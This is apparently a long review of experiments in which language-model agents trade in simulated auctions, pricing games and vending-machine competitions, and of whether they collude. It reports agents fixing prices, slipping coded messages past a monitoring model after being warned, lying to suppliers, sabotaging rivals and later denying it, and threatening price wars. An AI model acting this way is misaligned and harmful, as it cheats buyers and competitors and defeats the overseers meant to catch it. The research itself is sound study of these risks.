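The GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, who were more willing to lower an ask to get a trade. A mixed group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers started with more varied asks, and its asks and trade prices settled just below 90. This group also had the highest average profit of the three, possibly because its more flexible members kept trade going.

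Buyers paid less on average to the mixed group than to the all-GPT group, yet the mixed group earned at least as much. This is a reason to doubt that mixing models protects buyers by making sellers less successful, since both sides can gain when more trades go through. But all three price intervals overlap, so the price ranking could easily change in another set of sessions.

### An overseer and an urgent message

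In some sessions, Agrawal and colleagues told the sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone it caught colluding. An overseer, also a language model, read the messages each round and scored them from 1 to 4. If it ever gave a 4, the sellers received a permanent warning and could send no more than five characters at a time.

The overseer brought the average price down from 90.52 to 86.24, about the same as, or slightly lower than, the price without any chat. The intervals for the two averages don't overlap. Coordination scores also fell, and asks varied more.

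The sellers often began by discussing prices openly. After they were caught, they kept trying to do so within the five-character limit, using arrows, emojis or a single word urging patience. One seller planned a message that would seem open to sharing information without suggesting price-fixing, which a firm that relied on reading messages would have some trouble detecting.

The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. The warning may have made the sellers more careful, or the character limit may have made it too hard to agree on a price. Running one session with only the warning and another with only the limit would separate the two effects and help an exchange judge whether a warning is enough.

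The urgent message had a larger effect. It came from the company's chief executive, who told each seller that buyers needed the metal, that stock was limited, and that management was scoring the seller on the average price of its completed trades. The executive also warned that a seller without healthy margins would be "decommissioned". The average price rose to 96.26, and adding the overseer made almost no difference.

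Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the sellers put pressure from their employer ahead of the risk of punishment. That seems to describe what the sellers did, but it is less clear that they colluded more. Under the chief executive's scoring, one trade at 97 is better than thirty at 90, so each seller has reason to refuse low bids whatever the others do. The researchers mention this possibility. Their sellers had the chat in every session with the urgent message, so the experiment can't show how high prices would have gone without the chat.

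The message was also bad for the company. Total profit was no higher than with the ordinary prompt, and the same rough division as before gives only about 23 trades per session.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so these prices are best read as first measurements. Cahyono partly updated them in October 2026 using GPT-6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, and kept both the seller chat and the chief executive's pressure. After 20 rounds, one of the five sessions was trading at 97.13 and the other four between 86.68 and 90.50. GPT-4.1 had averaged more than 96 under similar pressure.

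In every one of these sessions, all five sellers asked for the same price each round. They coordinated in the sense of acting alike, but they did not push the price up. Cahyono then continued each session for ten more rounds under different conditions. Even when the sellers lost their memories, their past messages and the pressure, they stayed at the last price, which their conversation may have helped to set, because they could read it in the public record of trades and match it.

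Cahyono treated this as a pilot and dropped the market because fresh sellers had no competitive price to return to. The five sessions suggest that the very high prices under pressure were partly specific to GPT-4.1. They can't show that newer models collude less, because there were so few of them and no sessions without chat for comparison.

### Eight rounds with an optional chat

Lech Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a wider range of models in a smaller auction. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. They could see past trades but not one another's current offers. The price of each trade was again halfway between the bid and the ask. Mazur told each agent to maximise its total profit over the session. The agents could send messages to any buyer or seller who accepted them, and the prompt explained how to do this but didn't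 suggest what to use the messages for. An agent could also stay silent.

An agreement typically began with one seller proposing a minimum ask to the other two, often with a reason such as avoiding undercutting, and asking them to confirm.

Sellers relied mostly on talk to enforce their agreements. They reminded one another not to undercut, and one complained that a rival's aggressive pricing was hurting everybody. A Claude Opus 4 seller wrote, "We need firmer commitment to 85+ asks." The published excerpts show no clear case of sellers starting a price war to punish a cheat. With only eight rounds, such a punishment would have had little time to work.

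Some agreements went beyond a common price floor. Sellers took turns winning trades. One would ask for 70 and another for 71, so that the first got the trade, and they would swap places in the next round. This requires more trust than a price floor, because the seller who gives way in one round relies on the other to do the same in the next. A Grok 4 seller assigned ask levels to the others and told one of them to sit out a round in which that seller could not trade profitably.

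Sellers also made deals with buyers, including in games where Mazur had disabled messages between agents on the same side. In one of these games, a Claude Opus 4 seller and a buyer agreed that the seller would ask for 40 and the buyer would bid 64, which gave a price of 52. They repeated the arrangement six times. The auction matches the lowest asks with the highest bids, so such a pair is matched first and knows the price in advance. This probably harms the other traders, who make their offers without knowing what price they will get.

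These deals are harder to condemn than a price floor. In most markets, a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are doing ordinary business. The deals are questionable here because the auction was supposed to keep offers secret. Unlike a cartel, they may also lower prices, because a seller with a private deal doesn't need to respect the minimum that the others agreed on.

Mazur had OpenAI's o3 read the logs and give each model's conduct an "illegality score" out of 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75 per cent of its games, the highest rate among the 13 models. DeepSeek R1 followed with 71 per cent and o4-mini with 62. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the middle with 39, Claude Opus 4 had 36, GPT-4o had 23, and Grok 3 Beta had the lowest rate, 19 per cent. These rates are for 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

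Mazur gives no number of games per model and no margins of error with the rates. The scorer, o3, was also one of the models tested and received 51 per cent. Its scores combine price floors with the more ambiguous deals between buyers and sellers. Several models also played in the same games, and Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 10 in one of them. A model that tends to accept other agents' proposals would therefore get a higher rate if those agents proposed collusion more often. The gap between 19 and 75 per cent probably reflects some real difference between the models, but the order of those in the middle is weak evidence that they differ.

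### Did the prompts invite collusion?

Giving sellers both a profit target and a private channel arguably invites them to collude, and this objection applies to both auctions. Agrawal and colleagues themselves expected capable models to treat the chat as an "implicit nudge" towards collusion, and their sellers had no deliveries to arrange or standards to agree on.

Mazur's prompt went further in one respect, describing the agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and assigning risk checks and wider strategy to a separate system. This implied that any concerns about competition law were not the agent's responsibility. However, Mazur's channel had a more innocent use than Agrawal's, since buyers and sellers could also negotiate through it.

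The objection is strong against the claim that these agents would collude in any market, but weaker against the claim that they failed to refuse. A sales manager with a profit target and a competitor's phone number has much the same opportunity, and the law still prohibits the manager from fixing prices. Mazur's models also differed greatly under the same instructions, so it must have been possible to resist the invitation to collude.

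*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* cites laboratory evidence that people also keep colluding when they can communicate, even in games of fixed length, where backward induction predicts that collusion will collapse. The two auction experiments included no human traders, so they cannot show that language models are more willing to collude than people in the same position.

As one remedy, Mazur proposes telling the agents that they must comply with antitrust law and must not coordinate prices, but reports no results. Keppo and colleagues found that explicit anti-collusion instructions changed the prices sellers charged in a different kind of market. Another test would give the agents a legitimate use for the channel, such as scheduling deliveries, and count how often they discussed prices. That would be closer to how firms might connect their agents, and it would answer much of the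 objection.

Both groups of sellers in Agrawal's experiment had the same profit instruction, so adding the chat made the difference. The sellers may have read the chat as a hint, or used it to agree on a number, or both. Distinguishing these explanations would require another comparison, such as a third group of sellers whose chat appeared to work but never delivered their messages.

Mazur's transcripts have no comparison set of games with the chat turned off. The auction was adapted from Mazur's *BAZAAR* (2025), which does not allow messages, but *BAZAAR* has eight traders, 30 rounds and a wider variety of market conditions, so its prices can't serve as a baseline. The transcripts show that models from many developers would propose fixing prices and that others would agree, but not how much the agreements cost buyers. One Claude Sonnet 4 seller boasted that the group had pushed the price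 from 66 to 83, but the price might have risen anyway.

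## Price-setting sellers with and without a private channel

In a Bertrand game, sellers post a price and let customers decide, as most shops do, whereas sellers in an auction have to find a buyer who accepts their price. Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents. They all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

Sellers with a private back channel began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one seller told the others that everyone's wholesale cost was 10 and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round, the sellers had explicitly agreed on price floors. *Emergent Misaligned Communication* doesn't count talk about wholesale costs as collusion, although in this case it was the first step towards a price floor.

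When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the sellers could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. It may be right, but matching alone doesn't show it, since competing sellers of an identical product also end up at the same price. The level of the shared price matters, because 18 would reflect a lack of competition, while 10.01 would be close to the lowest price buyers could get.

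Anthropic reports no price levels for either version of the game. It also omits the number of runs, the model, the full prompts, and whether the sellers knew when the game would end. The messages are direct evidence that sellers who could talk agreed on a price floor, but without prices, readers cannot tell how much the channel cost buyers. The claim about the silent sellers needs support from experiments with published prices.

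### How prices can rise without a message

Bichler and colleagues paired an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a fixed pricing rule that raised its price one step after a round with any sales and lowered it one step after a round with none. Prices ran in 20 equal steps from 0.10, the cost of a unit, to 0.36, the most buyers would pay. The buyers followed the same rules as in the simple pricing game.

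From the third round on, the agent charged the same price as the rule. Each tie gave the rule half the buyers, which counted as a sale, so the rule raised its price one step and the agent did the same. By round 21 both were charging 0.36, and they stayed there until the run ended at round 100.

In most of those rounds, the agent could have taken every buyer by charging one step less. But the rule-based seller would then have sold nothing and lowered its next price, leaving less profit to compete for. An agent that foresees this has a reason to match the price, even without any proposal or promise. This price cut is a much milder punishment than grim trigger, under which one undercut ends the high price permanently.

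This is a single run against an unusually predictable opponent. It shows that one adaptable seller can be enough to produce a high price, but a market of real sellers would contain several adaptable ones, and each could try to exploit the others.

### The two-seller design

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) set the pattern for research on two adaptable sellers. Its agents sell competing products and cannot send messages. Each round, an agent reads the record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and its own notes on its plans and insights, then sets one price. The prompt tells each agent that its top priority is the user's long-run profit.

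Prices settled above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues report that the wording of the prompt affected how high prices went, but they stayed above that level with every wording. Prices also stayed above it when the two products differed in quality and when demand varied at random.

The prompts look harmless in the versions that Bichler and colleagues adapted. One instructs the agent to explore many strategies but avoid anything that would undermine profitability. Another allows risky exploration and adds that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units. This is common knowledge, but the reminder points the agent towards undercutting. Bichler and colleagues call the prompt without the reminder "collusion-prone", although it doesn't mention cooperation.

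Fish and colleagues concluded that worry about price wars helped keep prices high. Agents in later experiments often expressed this worry too. In one of Keppo and colleagues' runs, an agent mentioned avoiding a price war 97 times in fewer than 345 rounds. Bichler and colleagues searched their agents' notes for set phrases and found talk of price wars in 20 per cent of the notes from agents with the Fish design, compared with 1 per cent in a different set-up where prices fell.

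Phrase counts are weak evidence of a cause, because a model trained on business writing may mention price wars simply because such writing often does. The evidence is stronger for some of Bichler's agents, whose stated reasons at least matched their actions. They turned down a price that would have won them the current round, and wrote that undercutting could lead the rival to charge less later.

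### What the sellers can see

Bichler and colleagues then put two copies of the Fish-style agent in the tougher market with identical products.

This market has more than one competitive price because prices move in steps. If both sellers charge k steps above cost and split the buyers equally, each earns k/2 steps of profit per buyer in the market. A seller who undercuts by one step gets all the buyers and earns k − 1 per buyer, which is more than k/2 only if k is greater than 2. Shared prices of 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126 (zero, one and two steps above cost) therefore all count as competitive, because neither seller gains by undercutting them.

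The researchers compare outcomes using a price index that is 0 at cost and 1 at the ceiling of 0.36. In this market, the index of the lowest price equals the sellers' share of the total gains from trade. The Fish-style agents left buyers with 15 per cent of those gains, which implies an index of about 0.85, or a lowest price of roughly 0.32.

The agents that read summaries and issued probability distributions competed, even though they were copies of the same model. They made decisions only every 25 or 50 rounds, using summaries of their own results that left out the rival's prices. Buyers kept 95 per cent of the gains, which implies an index of about 0.05.

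Prompt wording doesn't explain the difference. The agents that decided every 25 rounds had a neutral prompt, but those that decided every 50 rounds competed even though their prompt had the same profit-first wording as the Fish-style agents' prompt.

To find out what does explain it, the researchers changed parts of the set-up separately and in combination, running each version five times in a market where the products differ. In this market, an index of 0 means the competitive price of about 1.47, and 1 means the monopoly price of about 1.93.

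The Fish-style agents started with an index close to 1. It stayed there when they had to choose from a fixed list of prices or give distributions over that list. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and the complete alternative set-up brought it down to 0.13. Individual runs varied widely, but the information available to the agents clearly mattered more than the form of their answers.

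Sellers with only a summary of their own results might compete because each one sees its lower prices doing better. Suppose two sellers are both drawing prices around 0.30. When one draws a price slightly above the other's, it sells nothing, and when it draws one slightly below, it gets every buyer. Its summary will show that lower prices did better, so it shifts towards them. The other seller does the same, and the process repeats from a lower starting point.

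Bichler and colleagues wrote a small program that searches in this way. It mostly repeats its recent prices, gives extra weight to the profitable ones, and raises prices cautiously. When it replaced the agent that decided every 25 rounds, it came closer to that agent's final prices than any other pricing rule they tried. The program has no representation of a rival, so it can't account for whether a price cut will provoke another.

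The agents' notes fit this account. Of the notes written by Fish-style agents, 94 per cent discussed the rival, for example how it might respond or how to undercut it. Of the notes written by agents that decided every 25 rounds, 34 per cent discussed the rival and 98 per cent discussed which of the agent's own prices had worked or failed.

These results make Anthropic's claim about the silent sellers more plausible. The listings board showed sellers every rival's price, which was the information that mattered most in Bichler's experiments. Sellers with that information may have little need for a private channel.

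### One seller holds the price and another undercuts it

But hiding prices doesn't always protect buyers. Bichler and colleagues also paired a Fish-style agent with one that read summaries and issued a new distribution every round. The two agents again sold identical products.

When the two agents could see each other's prices, their prices reached the top of the range after about 45 of the 300 rounds. In the last 100 rounds, the Fish-style agent always charged the maximum of 0.36. Its rival charged the same in two thirds of those rounds. In the other third, it charged one step less and took every buyer. Together they made 98 per cent of a monopolist's profit, of which the rival earned 66 per cent.

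The researchers call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". One seller, the anchor, keeps its price high, and the other wins customers by charging slightly less. The anchor still earns far more than it would in a price war, since it gets about a third of a near-monopoly profit, while in a price war the two sellers would evenly split almost no profit.

Neither seller was doing the best it could, though. The anchor could have matched its rival's occasional discount and kept half the buyers. The rival could have undercut in every round, which would have earned it about 95 per cent of the monopoly profit as long as the anchor didn't react. The theory of repeated games explains high prices by the threat of punishment, but here the price stayed high even though one seller kept undercutting and the other never punished it.

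In another run, the Fish-style agent played against a standard learning algorithm that could work out what every price would have earned. The algorithm stayed one or two steps below the agent's price and took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped holding its price high, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

When the Fish-style agent's prices were hidden from its rival, the rival could no longer price exactly one step below it. But the rival could tell from its own sales that high prices were working, so it raised its own prices too. The Fish-style agent occasionally cut its price to win back customers, then returned to the top. Buyers paid 0.26 on average, compared with 0.356 when both sellers could see everything, but this was still far above the competitive range. The rival earned 71 per cent of the profit despite knowing less.

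Each of these results comes from a single run, as does each test with more sellers. Three Fish-style agents averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, while four settled at the maximum from round 74 and shared the profit equally. Another run of either market might have gone differently, so these results don't show that a fourth seller raises prices. Two three-seller markets that mixed both types ended at or near the competitive level.

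The anchor-and-harvest runs give Bichler and colleagues another reason, besides the legal one, to avoid the word "collusion". Buyers paid almost what a cartel would have charged, but the sellers had not agreed on anything, and one regularly took the other's customers.

The researchers instead speak of "price regimes", meaning lasting or recurring price patterns. They also don't claim that these regimes are equilibria, which would require testing whether either seller could earn more by changing its strategy while the other kept responding as before. This caution seems right, given how much profit both sellers passed up.

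### Which changes broke the high prices

Real competitors also differ in ways besides what they can see. Keppo and colleagues tested several of these other differences using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, ending a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds in a row.

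The competitive price for two sellers was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. "Patient" sellers were told to value the next round's profit at 95 per cent of the current round's, and "short-sighted" sellers were told to ignore future profit. Unless the table indicates otherwise, the sellers were patient and saw one another's prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
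| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two, one of which can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | 21% |
| One agent, one fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |
| One agent, one adapting Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% |
| Three | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five | 1.51 | 3% |

The researchers had predicted the effects of patience and information from a model in which sellers follow grim trigger. Let G be the extra profit a seller makes from one undercut, L the profit it loses in every later round once the high price has collapsed, and ρ the probability that its rival notices the undercut. The seller keeps to the high price if the weight δ it puts on the next round satisfies

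δ ≥ G / (G + ρL).

With two sellers of an identical product, undercutting wins the rival's half of the profit (G), and a price collapse costs the seller its own half (L). G and L are therefore nearly equal, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). The threshold for δ is 1/2 if the rival always notices the undercut and 2/3 if it notices half the time. If the rival never notices, the threshold is 1, and no seller is patient enough to meet it.

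The seller with the better information is therefore more tempted to cheat, because its rival can't catch it. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stuck to 1.60. The better-informed seller tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55, undercutting its rival.

The model is less accurate about how far prices fall. Its condition requires both sellers to be patient, so a single short-sighted seller should bring the price all the way down to 1.47, but the mixed pair averaged 1.62. This is partly because a seller in this market can charge more when its rival does. When the rival charges 1.65, the best price for immediate profit is about 1.55 under the researchers' demand formula. A patient seller can therefore keep prices somewhat higher, much as the anchor did in Bichler's runs, even if its rival ignores future profits.

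Sellers took longer to settle on prices when their models differed in size, but the final prices were almost the same, so buyers benefited little. The 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one took 458 rounds on average, compared with 195 for two of the larger model. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the larger model acted as leader and the smaller as follower. Both were small versions of DeepSeek-R1, so this is a poor test of what would happen between models from different developers.

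The Q-learners were an older type of pricing program. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the last round's prices, and improves the estimates by trial and error. Earlier research had shown that identical Q-learners can keep prices high when they compete with each other. Q-learners paired with a language-model agent never settled, apparently because the agent held its price steady to encourage cooperation and the Q-learner didn't respond.

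Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that mixing the two kinds of program disrupts collusion entirely is too strong for the adapting Q-learner. Prices in those runs ended 8 per cent above the competitive level, slightly more than the 7 per cent in the runs with unequal information, which the researchers classify as medium collusion. The Q-learner runs never met the rule for stable prices, but stability matters less to buyers than the price itself.

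### Did five sellers really compete?

The percentages for three, four and five sellers need correcting because Keppo and colleagues compare all of them with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding sellers increases competition, which lowers the competitive price. The paper's demand formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five.

Three sellers charged 46 per cent above their competitive price, four charged 23 per cent above theirs, and five charged 15 per cent above theirs. The three sellers' average price of 2.00 is exactly what a single owner of all three products would have charged. Four sellers exceeded their competitive price by as much as two patient sellers exceeded theirs.

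Prices still fell when a fourth and a fifth seller joined, and the five sellers never settled on a common price. But buyers facing five sellers paid noticeably more than they should have, so the 3 per cent in the table does not show a return to competition. This also reduces the conflict with Anthropic's report that groups of up to eight colluded.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also reports a partial repeat of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per combination. Collusion was less fragile with this model than with the other. Two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31. The average fell to 2.00 when one seller was short-sighted and to 2.09 when the sellers had unequal information. These differences between sellers lowered prices, as predicted, but even the mixed pairs charged more than the monopoly price of 1.92.

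A price above the monopoly level also hurts the sellers, because it drives away too many buyers. By the demand formula, two sellers each earn only about 7 per cent more than at the competitive price if both charge 2.31, but about 50 per cent more if both charge 2.00. Making one GPT-5-mini seller short-sighted helped buyers, but it probably also helped the sellers by reducing their overcharging, so it is hard to call the result a breakdown of collusion.

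When the researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion, without explaining how, two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged only 1.04, barely above their cost of 1.00 and well below the competitive price. The instruction worked, but a firm that used it would lose most of its profit. The sellers may have taken "avoid collusion" to mean "charge as little as possible", although competition law requires only that they set their prices independently. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction and that regulators might be unable to check whether they had.

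### Do copies collude because they are alike?

Anthropic explains its own results differently, describing agents as "low variance" because they often act the same way in situations where people would act differently from one another. Agents with the same model, software and information are especially likely to do so, like the 18 coding agents that chose the same branch name. Anthropic argues that this similarity can remove the natural pressure to compete.

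The earlier example of three sellers and twelve buyers shows how that could happen. A seller that cuts its price from 20 to 19 earns 108 if the others stay at 20. If the sellers are copies that all make the same cut in the same round, each earns only 36, less than the 40 it earned at 20. Undercutting raises a seller's profit only if the others don't do it too, so when copies always change prices together, their results never include the profit from undercutting alone.

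One of Bichler and colleagues' tests of standard learning algorithms is probably the purest example of this effect. The UCB algorithm scores each price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus for prices it has seldom tried, and picks the price with the highest score. Two copies of UCB ended with a price index of 0.93, close to the maximum. UCB paired with a different algorithm, PPO, ended at 0.25, and most of its other pairings became competitive.

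Bichler and colleagues don't explain the result for the copies, but UCB chooses prices with little or no randomness. Two copies that try the prices in the same order will keep charging the same price, so each will learn that the highest price earns the most. UCB has no language, plans or fear of price wars, so sellers can reach a high price without any of these.

However, acting alike can also have the opposite result. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to one another and all settled on the same strategy. They then all defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Defecting corresponds to undercutting in a market, so the equivalent for sellers would be a price war.

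Similarity can explain why agents make the same choice, but not which choice they make. Perhaps the models learned to play the two games differently, since textbooks use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why people defect, while business writers warn against price wars. The length of the game could also matter, because agents that know which round is the last have a reason to defect in it. Anthropic doesn't report when the agents defected or whether they knew how long the game would last.

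The other pricing experiments also show that similarity isn't enough to stop agents from competing. Bichler's summary-reading agents competed even though they were copies with identical set-ups, and Keppo's pairs of short-sighted sellers competed too. Similarity isn't always necessary either, since the Gemini agent reached the maximum price alongside a seller that followed a fixed rule and had nothing in common with it except the market.

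When sellers can't exchange messages, similarity probably makes it easier for them to settle on one price out of many, because copies of the same model are more likely to guess the same one. This would fit Keppo's finding that a larger and a smaller model reached almost the same price as two identical models but took more than twice as long.

Anthropic could test its explanation by repeating the pricing game with models from several developers while keeping the prompts, costs and listings board the same. If similarity between the models is the main cause, the mixed group should find it harder to match prices than the original group did, at least when its members can't talk. A private channel might remove most of that difference.

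## Rival vending businesses run by agents for a simulated year

The sellers in the pricing games only set prices. A real shopkeeper also chooses stock, haggles with suppliers and answers complaints, which gives them many more ways to help or hurt a competitor. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, built a game in which agents can do most of these things.

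### One machine or several

The game has a solo version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, and a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena. In the solo version, an agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some of the simulated suppliers are dishonest. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

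In the Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so the market resembles the simple Bertrand game, except that a machine can run out of stock. An agent can lie to a supplier in either version, but only the Arena has competitors with whom it can agree on prices.

The agents' instruction, as quoted in Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), is to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" after one year. This encourages ruthlessness even more plainly than the profit prompts in the auctions, although several models have not responded that way.

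Andon Labs scores each agent on its balance but publishes a ranking, and press reports often describe the aim as making more money than the other models. A price agreement that makes all the sellers richer helps an agent that wants a large balance, but an agent that wants to finish first gains as much from making its rivals poorer as from making itself richer. The agents have behaved as if they wanted both a large balance and first place.

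### Opus 4.6 and the three-dollar water

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 8,017 dollars in the solo test, beating the previous record of 5,478 by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 got all three competitors to agree to charge 2.50 dollars for standard items and 3.00 for water. A Sky News report, *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes the model as writing, "My pricing coordination worked."

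The same agent took advantage of the sellers it had recruited. When a machine run by one of OpenAI's models ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75 per cent. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so, Futurism reports.

The Kit Kat price is unattractive but ordinary commerce. The rival had few or none to sell, so customers bore most of the cost. Steering a competitor to an expensive supplier is closer to sabotage, because Opus 4.6 gained from it only if the competitor's business suffered. It may also have helped the price agreement hold, because a seller that pays 2.00 dollars for a bottle has much less room to undercut an agreed price than one that pays 1.50.

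Andon Labs saw similar conduct from two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) says GPT-5.5 used "clean tactics", but its source is Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI. Andon Labs' later reports support his claim at least on collusion, since GPT-5.5 never accepted a price agreement in the games they describe.

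### Opus 4.8 colludes less and earns less

Opus 4.8 followed in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price agreements, though less often than its predecessors, and that the company found none of the earlier models' other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Opus 4.8 also did much worse in the solo test and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

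Honesty alone does not explain Opus 4.8's weak profits. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, left its machine mostly empty for long stretches, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It also paid suppliers about twice what Opus 4.7 paid. Honesty can't explain the empty machine, but it might explain part of the difference in supplier payments, since Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers.

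Opus 4.8 also did much better when Andon Labs set it to reason less. At the highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens (units of text), which filled its working memory sooner. It therefore condensed its history more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that it lost information each time.

Opus 4.8 set some high prices for reasons unrelated to collusion, though a researcher who looked only at the prices might have suspected a cartel. In the Arena, it charged much more for Coke than its rivals did and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, writing about "premium positioning".

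When Opus 4.8 did collude, its reasoning discussed the collusion openly. Before replying to one proposal, it considered whether this was something it would "get reported for". It noted that the simulation allowed competitors to send messages, and accepted because "tacit price coordination isn't flagged as against rules here", although an agreement made by email is not tacit. It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent.

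Opus 4.8 frequently threatened a price war against sellers who abandoned an agreed price. It told one of them that it and a third seller had far deeper reserves, and that the offender "would bleed out first". In the theory of repeated games, sustaining collusion requires a credible threat of punishment, and this threat came closer to that than the complaints about undercutting that sellers mostly made in Mazur's auctions. The remark about reserves gave the offender a reason to believe that Opus 4.8 would start a price war even though it would lose money too.

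When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. In one case, it wrote that raising prices together was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". This difference matters to a firm that wants to use such an agent, because one that declines only to avoid a penalty will probably collude wherever it expects none. Opus 4.8 colluded in some cases and declined in others, depending on what it took the rules to be.

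### Fable 5 makes the proposals

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on five Arena games run in June between Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Only Fable 5 ever proposed a price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Five games are very few, so the company ran 24 more in other business simulations of its own. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples this small, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to collude (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, p ≈ 0.10). The result suggests that Fable 5 colludes more, but another dozen runs of each model could easily strengthen or erase that evidence.

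Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to make proposals. Andon Labs adjusted for this and found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's. But an agent that writes more may also propose a cartel first, leaving a quieter agent to accept an offer it would otherwise have made itself. Counting who proposed a cartel may therefore exaggerate the difference between the two models.

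Fable 5 proposed collusion but finished with the least money of the three models, behind the one that never colluded and the one that only accepted proposals. An agent that stays out of a cartel can do well by undercutting it. One seller benefited from undercutting in a similar way in Bichler's anchor-and-harvest runs, although there was no agreement in those runs.

One refusal by Fable 5 is harder to classify than its cartels. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* quotes it telling a rival, "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices". Privately, it reasoned that matching its rivals' higher prices would probably earn the most for everyone. NeuronFeed presents this as a sign of deception, but a competition lawyer would probably have given a human shopkeeper similar advice. If everyone matches prices, this may still be tacit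 collusion, which would not be included in a count of cartels.

### A floor of 2.15 and a price of 2.14

The July games brought together OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their vending machines stood side by side on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. Each agent appeared to the others under a human name. The agents knew the others were AIs but not which model was behind which name.

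All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

Suppose thirty people a day each want a bottle and buy from the cheapest machine. If all three sellers charge 2.15 dollars, each gets ten customers and earns 65 cents a bottle, or 6.50 dollars a day. If only Sol drops its price to 2.14, it gets all thirty customers and earns 64 cents a bottle, or 19.20 dollars a day, as long as its machine has thirty bottles in it. If it runs out after fifteen, the other customers go to its rivals.

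Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day, it wrote to Sol and accused it of manipulation, but said it would not report Sol because Sol's actions were competitive rather than fraudulent. It then cut its own price to 2.14. Sol responded by asking the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. These details come from *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report.

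Sol asked management to enforce a price agreement that it had already broken. Opus 5's view was more sensible, since undercutting a cartel normally benefits customers, though this cut saved them only one cent.

Matching the lower price was a weak punishment. In the example, Sol gains an extra 12.70 dollars on the day it undercuts. Once Opus 5 and Kimi K3 have matched its price, each seller again has ten customers and earns 6.40 dollars a day, only ten cents less than under the agreement. At that rate, Sol would take 127 days to lose the 12.70 dollars it had gained. If the others had dropped their prices to cost, as grim trigger requires, Sol would have lost 6.50 dollars a day and been worse off within two days. In theory, three patient sellers can maintain an agreement for a year, but not if the only penalty for cheating is that the others match a one-cent price cut.

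TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint to management got the same automatic answer, "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." Management never stepped in, so the agents could learn that complaints had no consequences for an agent that cheated.

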